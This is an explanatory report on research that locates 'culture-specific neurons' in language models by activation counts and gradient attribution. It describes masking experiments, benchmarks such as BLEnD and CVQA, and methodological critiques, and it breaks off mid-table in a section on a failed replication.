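# Culture-specific neurons in language models: where holidays, customs and social norms are stored

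## What is a culture neuron?

A culture neuron is a unit inside a language model that researchers have linked to one culture's food, festivals, manners or values. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, contain hundreds of thousands of units or more. Since 2025, several groups have searched open models, whose internals anyone can download, for the few thousand units that matter most when a question concerns, say, Iran or Mexico. They want to know whether a model stores its knowledge of each culture in a separate part or spreads it across parts that also do other work. Separate storage could make it easier to correct a model's ignorance of one culture without disturbing the rest.

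One test for culture neurons used tilgul, a sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery (unrefined cane sugar) that Marathi speakers in western India share at the January festival of Makar Sankranti. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) showed a picture of tilgul to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images as well as text, and asked on which of four occasions people typically eat it. The model chose Makar Sankranti. It gave the same answer after they switched off a random one percent of its neurons, roughly 5,300 out of 530,000. When they switched off the same number of neurons picked for their activity on questions about Marathi-speaking India, the answer changed. The model could still read the question and answer with a listed option, but it chose the wrong Indian festival, Rakshabandhan with one way of selecting the neurons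 and Akshay Tritiya with another.

The tilgul item illustrates the kind of effect researchers look for, but the evidence has to come from averages over many questions. On the full set of 101 Marathi test questions, switching off the neurons that Zhao and colleagues' method picked for Marathi raised accuracy by 4.0 points, or about four more correct answers. They suggest that this may have removed some noisy or harmful signals along with the useful ones. Across 25 cultural groups, switching off the neurons the method picked for a culture lowered the same model's accuracy by 5.5 points on that culture and 0.6 points on the others.

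### The parts of the model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, in a model like Qwen2.5-VL, patches of an image), and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, write the step for layer l as

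hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention module and f is the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP layer works on each token position separately, and researchers often credit it with recalling facts. On that picture, attention would carry "sesame sweet" from the image to the place where the answer forms, and the MLP layers would supply the link to Makar Sankranti.

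The neurons of this report sit mostly inside the MLP layers. In current models each of them computes two numbers from the residual stream. One is the gate value g, which passes through a function that lets positive values through and squeezes negative ones towards zero. The other is a plain weighted sum u. Their product then scales a fixed vector v that belongs to that neuron alone, and the layer's output is the sum over all its neurons:

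f = g₁u₁v₁ + g₂u₂v₂ + g₃u₃v₃ + …

A neuron can only add more or less of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Most studies say that it "fires" when its gate value is above zero. Masking, or ablation, means setting the gate value to zero while the model runs. This removes the neuron's term from the sum. The rest of the model runs as usual, though later layers receive a slightly different stream. Yamamoto and colleagues count 458,752 MLP neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,333,248 in Gemma-3-27B. They also treat units inside the attention modules as neurons, which the other culture studies do not.

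### Where the idea came from

The search for culture neurons builds on two earlier searches. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons linked to single facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" in several wordings, estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of "Dublin", and kept the neurons that scored highly under most of the wordings, about four per fact out of nearly 37,000. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 percent.

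A 29 percent cut is striking for four neurons, but it leaves most of the probability intact, so these neurons can hardly hold everything BERT stores about Dublin. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that such neurons amount to stored knowledge at all.

A neuron can be very active during a question and contribute next to nothing to the answer. As a comparison, Dai and colleagues also picked about four neurons per fact simply by how strongly the neurons fired. Masking these lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5 percent, and doubling their activity did not raise it. Much the same neurons fired strongly whatever the fact. Two facts of unrelated kinds shared 1.9 of them on average, against 0.09 for the neurons chosen by their estimated effect.

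In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied whole languages instead of single facts, and again used firing to identify neurons. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through models such as LLaMA-2, recorded how often each neuron fired on each language, and selected the one percent whose firing was most concentrated on one or two languages. When they masked the Chinese neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, the average grade of its Chinese answers fell from 4.3 to 2.5 on a ten-point scale, while masking random neurons left it at 4.2. Asked in simplified Chinese to describe the view from Everest, the masked model produced a jumble of traditional characters and English.

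Firing worked for languages, though it had failed for facts, partly because Tang and colleagues compared firing between languages instead of using its raw strength. Language also marks nearly every token of a text, whereas a custom may appear in two or three words of a long paragraph. Yamamoto and colleagues give this difference as a reason to distrust firing counts when looking for culture neurons.

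Even the language neurons were not entirely specific to one language. The Chinese and Japanese sets shared about a quarter of their neurons. Masking the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish from 3.5 to 2.3, nearly as large a drop as for French itself.

Studies of culture neurons use both methods. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the firing measure used for languages to cultures, and Zhao and colleagues tested several variants of it. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on the right answer, an approach that began with studies of facts in BERT. Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from this choice of method.

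### Three claims under one name

Researchers who call a neuron a culture neuron may mean that it fires on a culture's texts, that it is necessary for the model's answers about that culture, or that it is specific to that culture. Each claim needs separate evidence, and one can be true of a neuron without the others.

The weakest claim about a culture neuron is that it fires on questions about a particular culture. This is also the easiest claim to establish, since it only takes counting, but a neuron may fire on questions about India just because they contain the word "India". Yamamoto and colleagues separate neurons that "merely respond to culture-related tokens" from those that support the answer, and they discard the ones that only help the model keep track of a country's name.

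To show that a model needs certain neurons to answer questions about a culture, researchers have to mask those neurons and see whether the answers get worse. The masks remove hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so a drop in accuracy reflects the whole set and gives little evidence about any one neuron. The model may also need a neuron for reasons unrelated to culture. If masking ruined the model's ability to choose among four options, its score on questions about Marathi festivals would fall along with every other score.

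The claim that a neuron serves only one culture is much stronger, because it requires that masking the neuron not affect how the model handles other cultures, other tasks or the language that goes with the culture. Zhao and colleagues expressly do not make this claim. Their neurons respond more to one culture than to others, but may well have other functions. Namazifard and Galke go a step further and remove from each culture's neurons those that are also specific to its language. They call the remaining ones pure culture neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues instead distinguish culture-specific neurons, which matter more for one culture than for others, from culture-general neurons, which matter for cultural questions about any country and much less for other tasks.

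In this report, a "culture-specific neuron" is a neuron that researchers selected because it responds to, or matters for, one culture more than others. The term describes only how the neuron was chosen, so whether it is actually specific to that culture still has to be tested.

### The tests, and what they count as a culture

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of question sets. *BLEnD*, by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions with 500 question templates, 92 of them on holidays, celebrations and leisure. A typical task is to name a common snack for preschool children in the UK. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave, so a model that confuses two traditions scores lower.

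In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,696 questions on 45 regions and had five local people check each one. They also found that the easier, multiple-choice version, which Yamamoto and colleagues use, can be partly answered without reading the questions. Always picking the option whose wording is closest to the country's name, as "chopsticks" is to "China", scores 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the drop in score when neurons are masked may therefore reflect lost word associations, a shallow form of cultural knowledge.

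The tilgul item comes from *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 10,374 questions about pictures. Contributors who knew the place wrote each question to require the picture, and added three plausible wrong options.

Testing manners and values requires other formats. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 very short stories based on etiquette from 75 countries, and the model must judge whether the behaviour in each is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The stories don't indicate where they take place, so the judgement depends entirely on the country the tester supplies. In one, Michael finishes all his food at a friend's dinner party, which is bad manners in Egypt because leaving a little food shows that the host provided plenty. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses a worldwide survey of more than 90,000 people to test whether a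 model can predict a person's answers from their background, such as how they would rate the importance of leisure.

These tests use labels as proxies for culture without defining it, and the neuron studies use the same labels. Yamamoto and colleagues treat each country as a culture. Zhao and colleagues use pairs of country and language, such as India–Marathi, but in their main experiments they pool the six Indian pairs into one group, the four Indonesian pairs into another and the seven Spanish-speaking countries into a third. Namazifard and Galke represent each culture by a body of text in one of six languages, which mixes proverbs, poems, survey answers and much else.

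Tilgul is a regional food, and a plain "India" label would group it with the quite different foods that other parts of India eat at the same season. Sorting a corpus by language treats all English text as one culture, yet a model's scores can differ widely between cultures that share a language. Myung and colleagues report that on short questions asked in Korean, GPT-4's scores for South and North Korea differed by almost 32 points.

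All three labels also hide differences within a group. When Myung and colleagues asked five people from the same place the same everyday question, the most popular answer got 3.2 votes on average. The values survey records education and whether a person lives in a town or the countryside, and the original benchmark uses both, but Yamamoto and colleagues keep only the country's majority answer. Migrants, religious minorities and generational change hardly appear. A "Mexican neuron" therefore corresponds at best to what most respondents in Mexico said.

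### Modular or distributed

This literature contains two competing views of how language models store cultural knowledge. In the modular view, a model keeps what it knows about a culture in a small, separable set of parts, and removing them harms its knowledge of that culture and little else. In the distributed view, the knowledge is spread across many parts that also serve other cultures or tasks. The masking experiments can distinguish these views in three ways, one of which is to measure spillover, the damage that masking one culture's neurons does to the model's answers about other cultures.

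| What to measure | If knowledge is modular | If knowledge is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | A small set does most of the damage, and masking more adds little | Damage grows gradually with the size of the mask |
| Spillover | Close to zero | Other cultures lose accuracy too |
| Overlap | The sets for two cultures share few neurons | The sets share many neurons |

Low spillover is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mask that has no effect at all also has no spillover. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that handle images, masking neurons chosen by an older method disturbed other knowledge least but also suppressed the target knowledge less. The useful measure is the gap between the damage to the target culture and the damage to other cultures.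 Low overlap can also mislead, since some selection rules assign each neuron to a single culture, which makes overlap impossible.

Calling cultural knowledge "modular" could also mean either that it is separate from the model's other abilities, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, or that knowledge of one culture is separate from knowledge of another. Namazifard and Galke make the strongest claim for separation between cultures. They hold that models encode different cultures "in distinct neuron populations", and they found no pure culture neuron common to all six cultures they studied. Yamamoto and colleagues report something closer to a separation between cultural knowledge as a whole and other abilities. Their culture-general neurons, fewer than one percent of the total, matter for many countries at once and much less for ordinary language tasks. Masking the neurons they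 select for a single country also hurts performance on countries related to it by history or geography.

A model could be modular at one of these boundaries and distributed at the other. It could also have clusters, with knowledge of Mexico and Spain using many of the same neurons and knowledge of Iran using few of them. The predictions in the table all assume that the neuron is the right unit to count. If models pack several concepts into each neuron, a hypothesis known as superposition, then knowledge that is separable in some other unit would still look distributed when researchers mask neurons.

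## How are culture neurons found?

Researchers find culture neurons by scoring every neuron in a model and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Activation-based methods score a neuron by how often it fires on material about each culture. Attribution-based methods estimate how much a neuron raises the probability of the right answer to a question about that culture. A neuron ranked near the top by one method can rank near the bottom by the other.

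### Counting how often neurons fire

The best-known activation-based method was first used to find language neurons. Tang and colleagues named it LAPE (language activation probability entropy), and Namazifard and Galke adapted it into CAPE by replacing languages with cultures. They ran each model on 10 million tokens of text for each of six cultures, one per language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). The text comes from MUREL, a collection they built from 69 existing datasets. They had to rewrite some of it first. For example, they turned a German survey item on whether family is important or unimportant in the respondent's life into plain statements, such as one that family is important.

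For each neuron and each culture c, they computed the firing rate:

p(c) = tokens of culture c on which the neuron fires ÷ all tokens of culture c

They then rescaled the neuron's six rates so that they add up to one,

q(c) = p(c) ÷ [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(6)]

and took the entropy of the result:

H = −[q(1) ln q(1) + q(2) ln q(2) + … + q(6) ln q(6)]

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across the six cultures. It is zero if the neuron fires for only one culture and ln 6 (about 1.79) if it fires equally often for all six. Namazifard and Galke ranked all MLP neurons by entropy and kept the one percent with the lowest entropy.

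Rescaling removes information about a neuron's overall level of activity. A neuron that fires on one Persian token in a million and on nothing else has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues also required a neuron's firing rate on at least one language to exceed 95 percent of all the rates they had measured. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes this threshold as removing neurons with weak activity everywhere, then determining which languages each remaining neuron belongs to. A neuron can belong to more than one language, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages, as long as its entropy is low.

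CAPE needs one more step, because the texts for each culture are also in a different language. A neuron with low entropy may be responding to Persian words rather than Persian culture. Namazifard and Galke therefore ran LAPE on the same models, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and removed the language neurons it found to get their pure culture neurons. But a neuron that narrowly missed being classed as a language neuron stays in the pure set, even if it fires on all kinds of Persian prose.

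### Comparing the top two cultures

Zhao and colleagues used the English version of every question to avoid the problem of language. They recorded neuron firing on 5,178 of the picture questions in CVQA, about half the set, and kept the rest for masking tests. They counted only questions that the intact model had answered correctly, because they assumed that activity during a wrong answer is mostly noise.

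Their own method, ConAct (short for contrastive activation margin), does without entropy. For each neuron, it finds the culture with the highest firing rate and the runner-up, and takes the difference:

margin = p(top culture) − p(runner-up)

ConAct can select a neuron only for its top culture. For each culture, Zhao and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest margins, up to one percent of the model's neurons. They compared ConAct with a version of LAPE and two simpler scores, LAP and MAD. LAP is a neuron's firing rate for a culture, and MAD is the distance between that rate and the neuron's average rate over all cultures. Because MAD ignores the direction of the difference, a neuron that fires unusually rarely for a culture can score as high as one that fires unusually often.

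"One percent" means different things in these studies. In CAPE, six cultures share one percent of the neurons. In ConAct, each of 25 cultures gets its own one percent, with no overlap, so up to a quarter of the model's neurons are assigned to a culture. The researchers chose these sizes, so they don't measure how much of a model deals with culture.

### A worked example

The following neurons are invented. Suppose that a researcher has measured their firing rates on six cultures, as in CAPE.

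| Invented neuron | Rate on Persian | Rate on Russian | Rate on each of the other four | Entropy (maximum 1.79) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 2% | 1.14 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 60% | 1.78 | 0.30 |

For neuron A, the six rates add up to 0.40. Rescaling gives 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each other culture, and the entropy is

H = −[0.75 ln 0.75 + 5 × 0.05 ln 0.05] ≈ 0.22 + 0.75 ≈ 0.96

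For neuron B, the rates add up to 0.68. Dividing each rate by that sum gives about 0.44 each for Persian and Russian and 0.03 for each of the others, so the entropy is 1.14.

Suppose the cut-off for the lowest one percent of entropies is 1.2 nats. CAPE then keeps A for Persian and B for both Persian and Russian, and drops C. If the cut-off were 1.0, CAPE would keep only A. ConAct ranks C slightly above A, and ranks B last because B has no single top culture. ConAct would miss B even if B supported knowledge of something common in both Iran and Russia, such as making tea with a samovar.

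The two methods disagree about neuron C because entropy depends on the ratios between firing rates, while the margin depends on the differences between them. Neuron A fires fifteen times as often on Persian as on anything else. Neuron C fires only one and a half times as often, but its rates are so high that the absolute difference is larger than A's.

The example also assumes a lenient activity threshold. Tang and colleagues' threshold came to 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. Both A and B would have failed that test, whatever their entropy.

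Real neurons seldom differ between cultures as much as A does. The standard deviation of A's firing rate across cultures is 0.10, while Zhao and colleagues found an average of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.17 for neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When differences are as small as that average, a slightly different choice of questions could change which culture a given neuron fires for most often.

Zhao and colleagues designed the margin for models in which many neurons have rates that vary widely relative to their average. A neuron in such a model may be far from its average for several cultures at once, and MAD would select it for each of them. The standard deviation exceeded the average rate in 12 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but in only 0.03 percent in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, another model that takes images. As they had predicted, ConAct isolated cultures better than MAD in Qwen and had no advantage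 in LLaVA.

### What firing counts miss

A custom comes up in only a few words of a text, so a neuron tied to it rarely fires. For example, a neuron that fires only on the word "Nowruz", the Persian new year, would fire on two percent of the tokens in a 100-token paragraph that mentions the festival twice. Its rate over a whole collection of Persian texts would be far lower, so an activity threshold would remove it.

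Any method that borrows its threshold from the search for language neurons has a serious problem when applied to culture. By requiring frequent firing, it removes the neurons most closely tied to a particular custom and favours those that respond to something present throughout the text, such as script, grammar or genre. ConAct has no such threshold, but it has a similar weakness because its firing rates cover every token of the prompt, including the instructions, which are the same for every question.

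Firing counts also treat a neuron as silent whenever its gate value is below zero. But the function applied to the gate value shrinks negative numbers without removing them entirely, and multiplying the result by the second number, u, can enlarge it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activations across seven languages, instead of only the share above zero. Of the English neurons it found, 63 to 72 percent had a negative average activation on English text, so a method that looks for high firing rates would miss them.

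In one test, the experimenters tried to switch a model's output from English to another language by changing its activations. This worked 75 percent of the time with the negative English neurons, but only 1 percent of the time with the English neurons found by LAPE. LAPE's neurons worked better for switching into English, with a success rate of 97 percent against 71. LAPE's firing counts had therefore identified neurons that help produce English but missed others that help switch the output to another language.

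Counting how often a neuron fires also misses differences in how strongly it fires. If a neuron fires on every token, weakly for five cultures and strongly for the sixth, its entropy is at the maximum and its margin is zero. Counting also depends on the gate value, which is only one of the two numbers that determine a neuron's contribution. The product of the two is positive about half of the time in every language, so counting how often it is positive gives little information. When applied to the product, LAPE lost about three quarters or more of its selectivity (the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in others). All of this evidence concerns languages, but CAPE and ConAct count firing in the same way, so they have the same limitations.

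### Estimating a neuron's effect on the answer

Yamamoto and colleagues wanted to find neurons that affect the answer, however often they fire. The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to mask it and see how much the probability of the right answer changes. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.13 million neurons by their count, which includes attention, so doing this for every neuron would take more than a million runs per question. Their pipeline, CULNIG, instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Scoring every neuron took up to four hours per model on one high-end graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

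Let n be a neuron's activation at one token and P the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient ∂P/∂n is the rate at which P changes when n changes slightly. The attribution score is the product of the two:

s = n × ∂P/∂n

This approximates the effect of zeroing the neuron. If P changed along a straight line as the activation moved from n to 0, its new value would be the old one plus the slope times the change in activation:

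P(0) ≈ P(n) + (0 − n) × ∂P/∂n = P(n) − s

The score is therefore roughly how much the probability of the right answer would drop if the neuron were off, or P(n) − P(0) ≈ s. Suppose P is 0.60, the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.01. The score is 0.02, so masking the neuron should lower P to about 0.58. An activation of −0.2 with a slope of −0.1 gives the same score, so neurons with negative activations can also have positive scores.

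A neuron has a different score at each token of the question. CULNIG takes the highest of them, on the grounds that only a few tokens carry cultural content. It then adds up these maxima over all questions, giving each question a weight equal to P:

S = sum over questions of P × (highest s at any token)

Selecting neurons by their maximum score over tokens, rather than their average, made a large difference. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked about 8,100 neurons selected by maximum in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on held-out BLEnD questions fell from 64.2 to 37.9 percent. Masking about the same number selected by average lowered it only to 59.5 percent. The drawback of the maximum is that a neuron that helps at one token and does harm at ten others is scored only on the one where it helps, although masking switches it off at all eleven.

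Because of the weights, questions that the model answers correctly and confidently count the most. ConAct has a similar bias because it ignores questions that the model got wrong. Both methods therefore have less evidence about cultures that the model knows poorly, where its answers most need correcting.

### CULNIG's controls

A neuron can score highly on cultural questions for reasons unrelated to culture. It may help the model answer in the right format or copy a country's name from one place to another. In Yamamoto and colleagues' summary of CULNIG, two of the four steps remove such neurons, and there is an extra filter for neurons that matter to several countries.

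The researchers selected neurons using 12,701 BLEnD questions on food, work and sport, and used the questions on education, family and holidays only for testing. For each selection question, they also made a control version without the question itself. For the item about preschool snacks in the UK, the control contains only the four options (cookie, egg, fruit and jelly) and the instruction to reply with a letter. They scored every neuron on both versions and subtracted the control score from the original score. The difference is near zero for a neuron that only helps the model produce a letter, because it scores about the same on both versions.

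Yamamoto and colleagues tested this control by running the pipeline without it. The pipeline then selected fewer neurons in Gemma-3-12B, 6,494 instead of 8,087, but masking them did more damage outside culture. Accuracy on a test of everyday common sense fell from 79.7 percent in the intact model to 70.1 percent, compared with 75.1 percent when they used the control. The subtraction had evidently kept neurons that the model needs for other tasks out of the selection.

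Every BLEnD question mentions a country, so some neurons may score highly only because they track the country's name. To identify these neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues created CountryRC, a set of short reading exercises whose answer is always a country named in the passage. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one and spends the summer there. The question is which country he went to, and answering it takes careful reading but no knowledge of either country. CULNIG discards the one percent of neurons that score highest on these exercises.

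The effect of this filter depends on the model. Without it, masking the selected neurons left Llama-3.1-8B with no correct answers on the CountryRC test and phi-4 with almost none. With it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96 percent and phi-4 scored 100 percent. The Gemma models and Qwen3-14B scored close to 100 percent either way. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the unfiltered mask must have done more to Llama-3.1-8B than remove some knowledge about countries.

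To find culture-general neurons, CULNIG takes the top 1 percent of MLP neurons and the top 0.2 percent of attention neurons after the subtraction, then applies the CountryRC filter. Yamamoto and colleagues masked more and more neurons in Gemma-3-12B and set these cut-offs at the point beyond which scores on cultural tests fell no faster than scores on other tests. They later reported results on the same tests, which may make the Gemma-3-12B results look stronger than they are. They did not use the other five models to set the cut-offs.

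For a single country, CULNIG uses only that country's questions and starts from the top 0.3 percent of all neurons. After the CountryRC filter, it compares each remaining neuron's score for the country with its scores for all 16 countries in BLEnD:

z = (score for this country − average over countries) ÷ standard deviation over countries

Neurons with a z-score below 0.5 drop out, because they probably contribute to several cultures.

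This is a low threshold. If a neuron is equally important for twelve of the sixteen countries and equally unimportant for the other four, its z-score is 0.58 for each of the twelve, so it can count as "specific" to all of them. The filter removes such a neuron only if it is equally important for at least thirteen countries. These shared neurons may partly explain why two countries' "specific" neurons overlap, or why masking one country's neurons hurts the model's performance on the other.

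CULNIG could easily give the opposite results from ConAct on the invented neurons. Suppose neuron A responds to Persian letters. It would not activate on questions in English, and zeroing it would not change the answers, so CULNIG would drop it. Suppose zeroing neuron B lowers the probability of the right answer by two percentage points on questions about Iran and Russia, and has no effect on questions about the other four cultures. Its z-score would then be 1.41 for Iran and for Russia, and CULNIG could keep it for both.

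None of the controls removes neurons that help the model recall facts in general. A neuron that is as useful for chemistry as for cuisine would remain after the subtraction, because the control version contains no question, and after the CountryRC control, because the answer is in the text. Yamamoto and colleagues can detect such neurons only afterwards, by checking whether the mask also harms performance on tests unrelated to culture.

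### Where gradient estimates go wrong

The attribution score assumes that the probability of the answer changes in a straight line as a neuron goes from its normal activation to zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined when such estimates fail, using models from five families. It found that most of the error comes from how later layers react to the change. The curvature from these layers was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the neuron itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a researcher cannot tell from the neuron alone whether to trust its score.

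Such errors may not cancel out over thousands of questions. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The estimates for a given component also tended to be wrong in the same direction from one prompt to the next. Adding up scores over 12,701 questions would preserve errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring a few hundred neurons per layer exactly and using the results to correct the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates.

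In both studies, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, whereas CULNIG's score estimates the effect of setting it to zero. CULNIG makes the same straight-line assumption, but its errors may therefore differ in size. Masking the selected neurons partly checks the scores. If accuracy on cultural questions falls sharply, the set must contain neurons that matter, but the test can't show which important neurons the scores missed.

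Attention neurons are especially easy to miss. An attention module divides a fixed total weight among the tokens. When one token already has nearly all of it, a small change in a neuron's activation barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if switching the neuron off would shift weight to other tokens. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives among queries and keys, which determine how the weight is divided. CULNIG also scores queries and keys, so it may underestimate how much they contribute to cultural answers.

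The scores also depend on the kind of question. In BLEnD's multiple-choice format, CULNIG tracks the probability of the correct answer's letter in a short piece of code. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the selection on NormAd's etiquette stories, only about a sixth of the neurons were the same. The two tests differ in both content and format, so either difference could explain the low overlap.

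### Comparing with random neurons

Researchers also mask an equally large set of randomly chosen neurons, because switching off thousands of neurons might harm a model no matter which ones they are. If accuracy falls much further when the selected neurons are masked, the number of masked neurons cannot fully explain the drop.

A single random set can mislead because it may include a few neurons that the model can't do without. Yamamoto and colleagues drew ten sets for each model. In Gemma-3-12B, scores on the four cultural tests hardly changed from set to set, with standard deviations below 0.6 points. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on CulturalBench had a standard deviation of 7 points across sets. Masking the culture-general neurons in that model lowered accuracy from 81.3 to 69.8 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant because the random sets varied so much. Zhao and colleagues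 used one random set per model for all cultures.

Random neurons are also a weak control, since most of them do little on any given question. A stricter control makes the random neurons resemble the selected ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested its language neurons against random neurons from the same layers, shifting the activations of both by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons did about one percent as much damage as shifting the selected ones, so the size of the intervention could not explain the effect.

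Neurons selected for a different culture can serve as a strict control because the same procedure selects them and only the culture label differs. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that masking a culture's LAPE neurons lowered accuracy on that culture by 4.4 points, while masking random neurons lowered it by only 0.5. But masking the LAPE neurons of other cultures also lowered it by 4.4 points. LAPE had found neurons that the model needed for these questions, but they were no more important for one culture than for another.

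## Do these neurons respond to culture or only to language?

Namazifard and Galke looked for culture neurons using texts in which each culture has its own language, so a neuron that seems to respond to Iranian culture may only respond to Persian. They tried to rule this out by subtracting the language neurons, and reported that more than half of the culture neurons remained. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure on one of the same models and found that masking the remaining neurons made little difference.

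### The MUREL study

Namazifard and Galke looked for culture neurons using MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens, with an average of 14.2 million for each of six cultures. Its 69 datasets reflect a very broad idea of culture, including proverbs, survey answers about values, moral judgements, fairy tales, poems, and material on how people refuse a request or apologise. They also cover dialect, slang and levels of formality, which makes it harder to separate culture from language, as Namazifard and Galke were trying to do. A neuron that fires on a German dialect responds to culture as MUREL defines it, though most people would say that it responds to language.

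Namazifard and Galke searched the models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and the older Llama-2-7B, which they treat as an English-only baseline. According to their preprint, an average of 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained as pure culture neurons after the subtraction.

The researchers masked different sets of neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted 100,000 tokens of unseen text from each culture. The sets were a culture's language neurons, all its culture neurons, its "pure" culture neurons (those that are not also language neurons), the neurons in both the language and culture sets, and random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking all the culture neurons did the most damage to predictions on that culture's texts. Masking only the pure ones did about 76.3 percent as much. Predictions on other cultures' texts barely worsened, and masking random neurons had a negligible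 effect. The other three models showed much the same pattern.

Namazifard and Galke conclude that the pure neurons have a disproportionate effect, since they make up 57 percent of the neurons but cause 76 percent of the damage. The comparison is loose, because the 57 percent is an average over models and the 76 percent appears in their account of Llama-3.1-8B. The damage from masking each group separately also need not add up to 100 percent. Masking only the neurons that belong to both sets might cause 60 percent of the full damage, even though masking only the pure ones causes 76 percent.

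In the preprint, Namazifard and Galke write that culture neurons can be changed "independently" of language neurons and of other cultures' neurons. In the published version, from December 2025, they write "largely independently".

### Why perplexity is a weak test

The measure of damage in the MUREL study was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

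perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity weights every token equally, and few tokens have anything to do with customs. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on a 100-token Persian paragraph that mentions Nowruz twice. If a mask removes the model's information about Nowruz, so that both mentions become a hundred times less likely, perplexity rises to about 4.4. If a different mask leaves that information intact but makes the model slightly worse at Persian, so that every token becomes 10 percent less likely, perplexity also rises to about 4.4. Perplexity therefore cannot distinguish the loss of information about the festival from a slight decline in Persian.

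Comparing cultures in the MUREL test doesn't show whether these neurons respond to culture or only to language, because the test pairs each culture with its own language. Masking neurons that handle only Persian verb endings, for example, would raise perplexity on the Persian texts but not on the English, German, Danish, Chinese and Russian ones, while masking an equal number of random neurons would have little effect. Namazifard and Galke found this pattern and read it as evidence of separate culture neurons. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need Persian texts that have nothing to do with Iran, such as a translated physics textbook, and texts about Iran in another language. MUREL allows neither comparison. Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that they relied on perplexity and call for broader tests of behaviour.

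### What the subtraction can leave behind

The case for neurons that respond only to culture therefore depends on subtracting the language neurons. This works only if the list of language neurons is complete, which is unlikely given the one percent cut-off.

Some apparent culture neurons may also be responding to the style of the texts. Namazifard and Galke looked for language neurons in Wikipedia, which is written in one formal style, and for culture neurons in MUREL, a collection that includes slang, dialogue and poetry. A neuron that responds to informal Persian would seldom fire on Persian Wikipedia, so it could be missed as a language neuron and counted as a "pure" Iranian culture neuron. Some of MUREL's datasets also exist in only one language. One consists of German dialect interviews, for example, so a neuron could look German only because it responds to transcribed speech.

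The subtraction also removes only the neurons specific to the culture's own language. A German culture neuron stays in the pure set if it was classed as specific to Danish but narrowly missed the threshold for German. The earlier search for language neurons found that Chinese and Japanese share some of them.

It is also unclear how much of a model's ability in a language these neurons account for. *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that intervening on language-specific neurons was not enough to improve results in low-resource languages on two standard tests, one of inference and one of reading comprehension. One possible reason is that much of the relevant processing happens in neurons that the method does not select. If so, subtracting the selected neurons would leave much of the language processing behind.

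### A replication that failed

Yamamoto and colleagues applied the MUREL study's own code to Gemma-3-12B. They obtained these sets:

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
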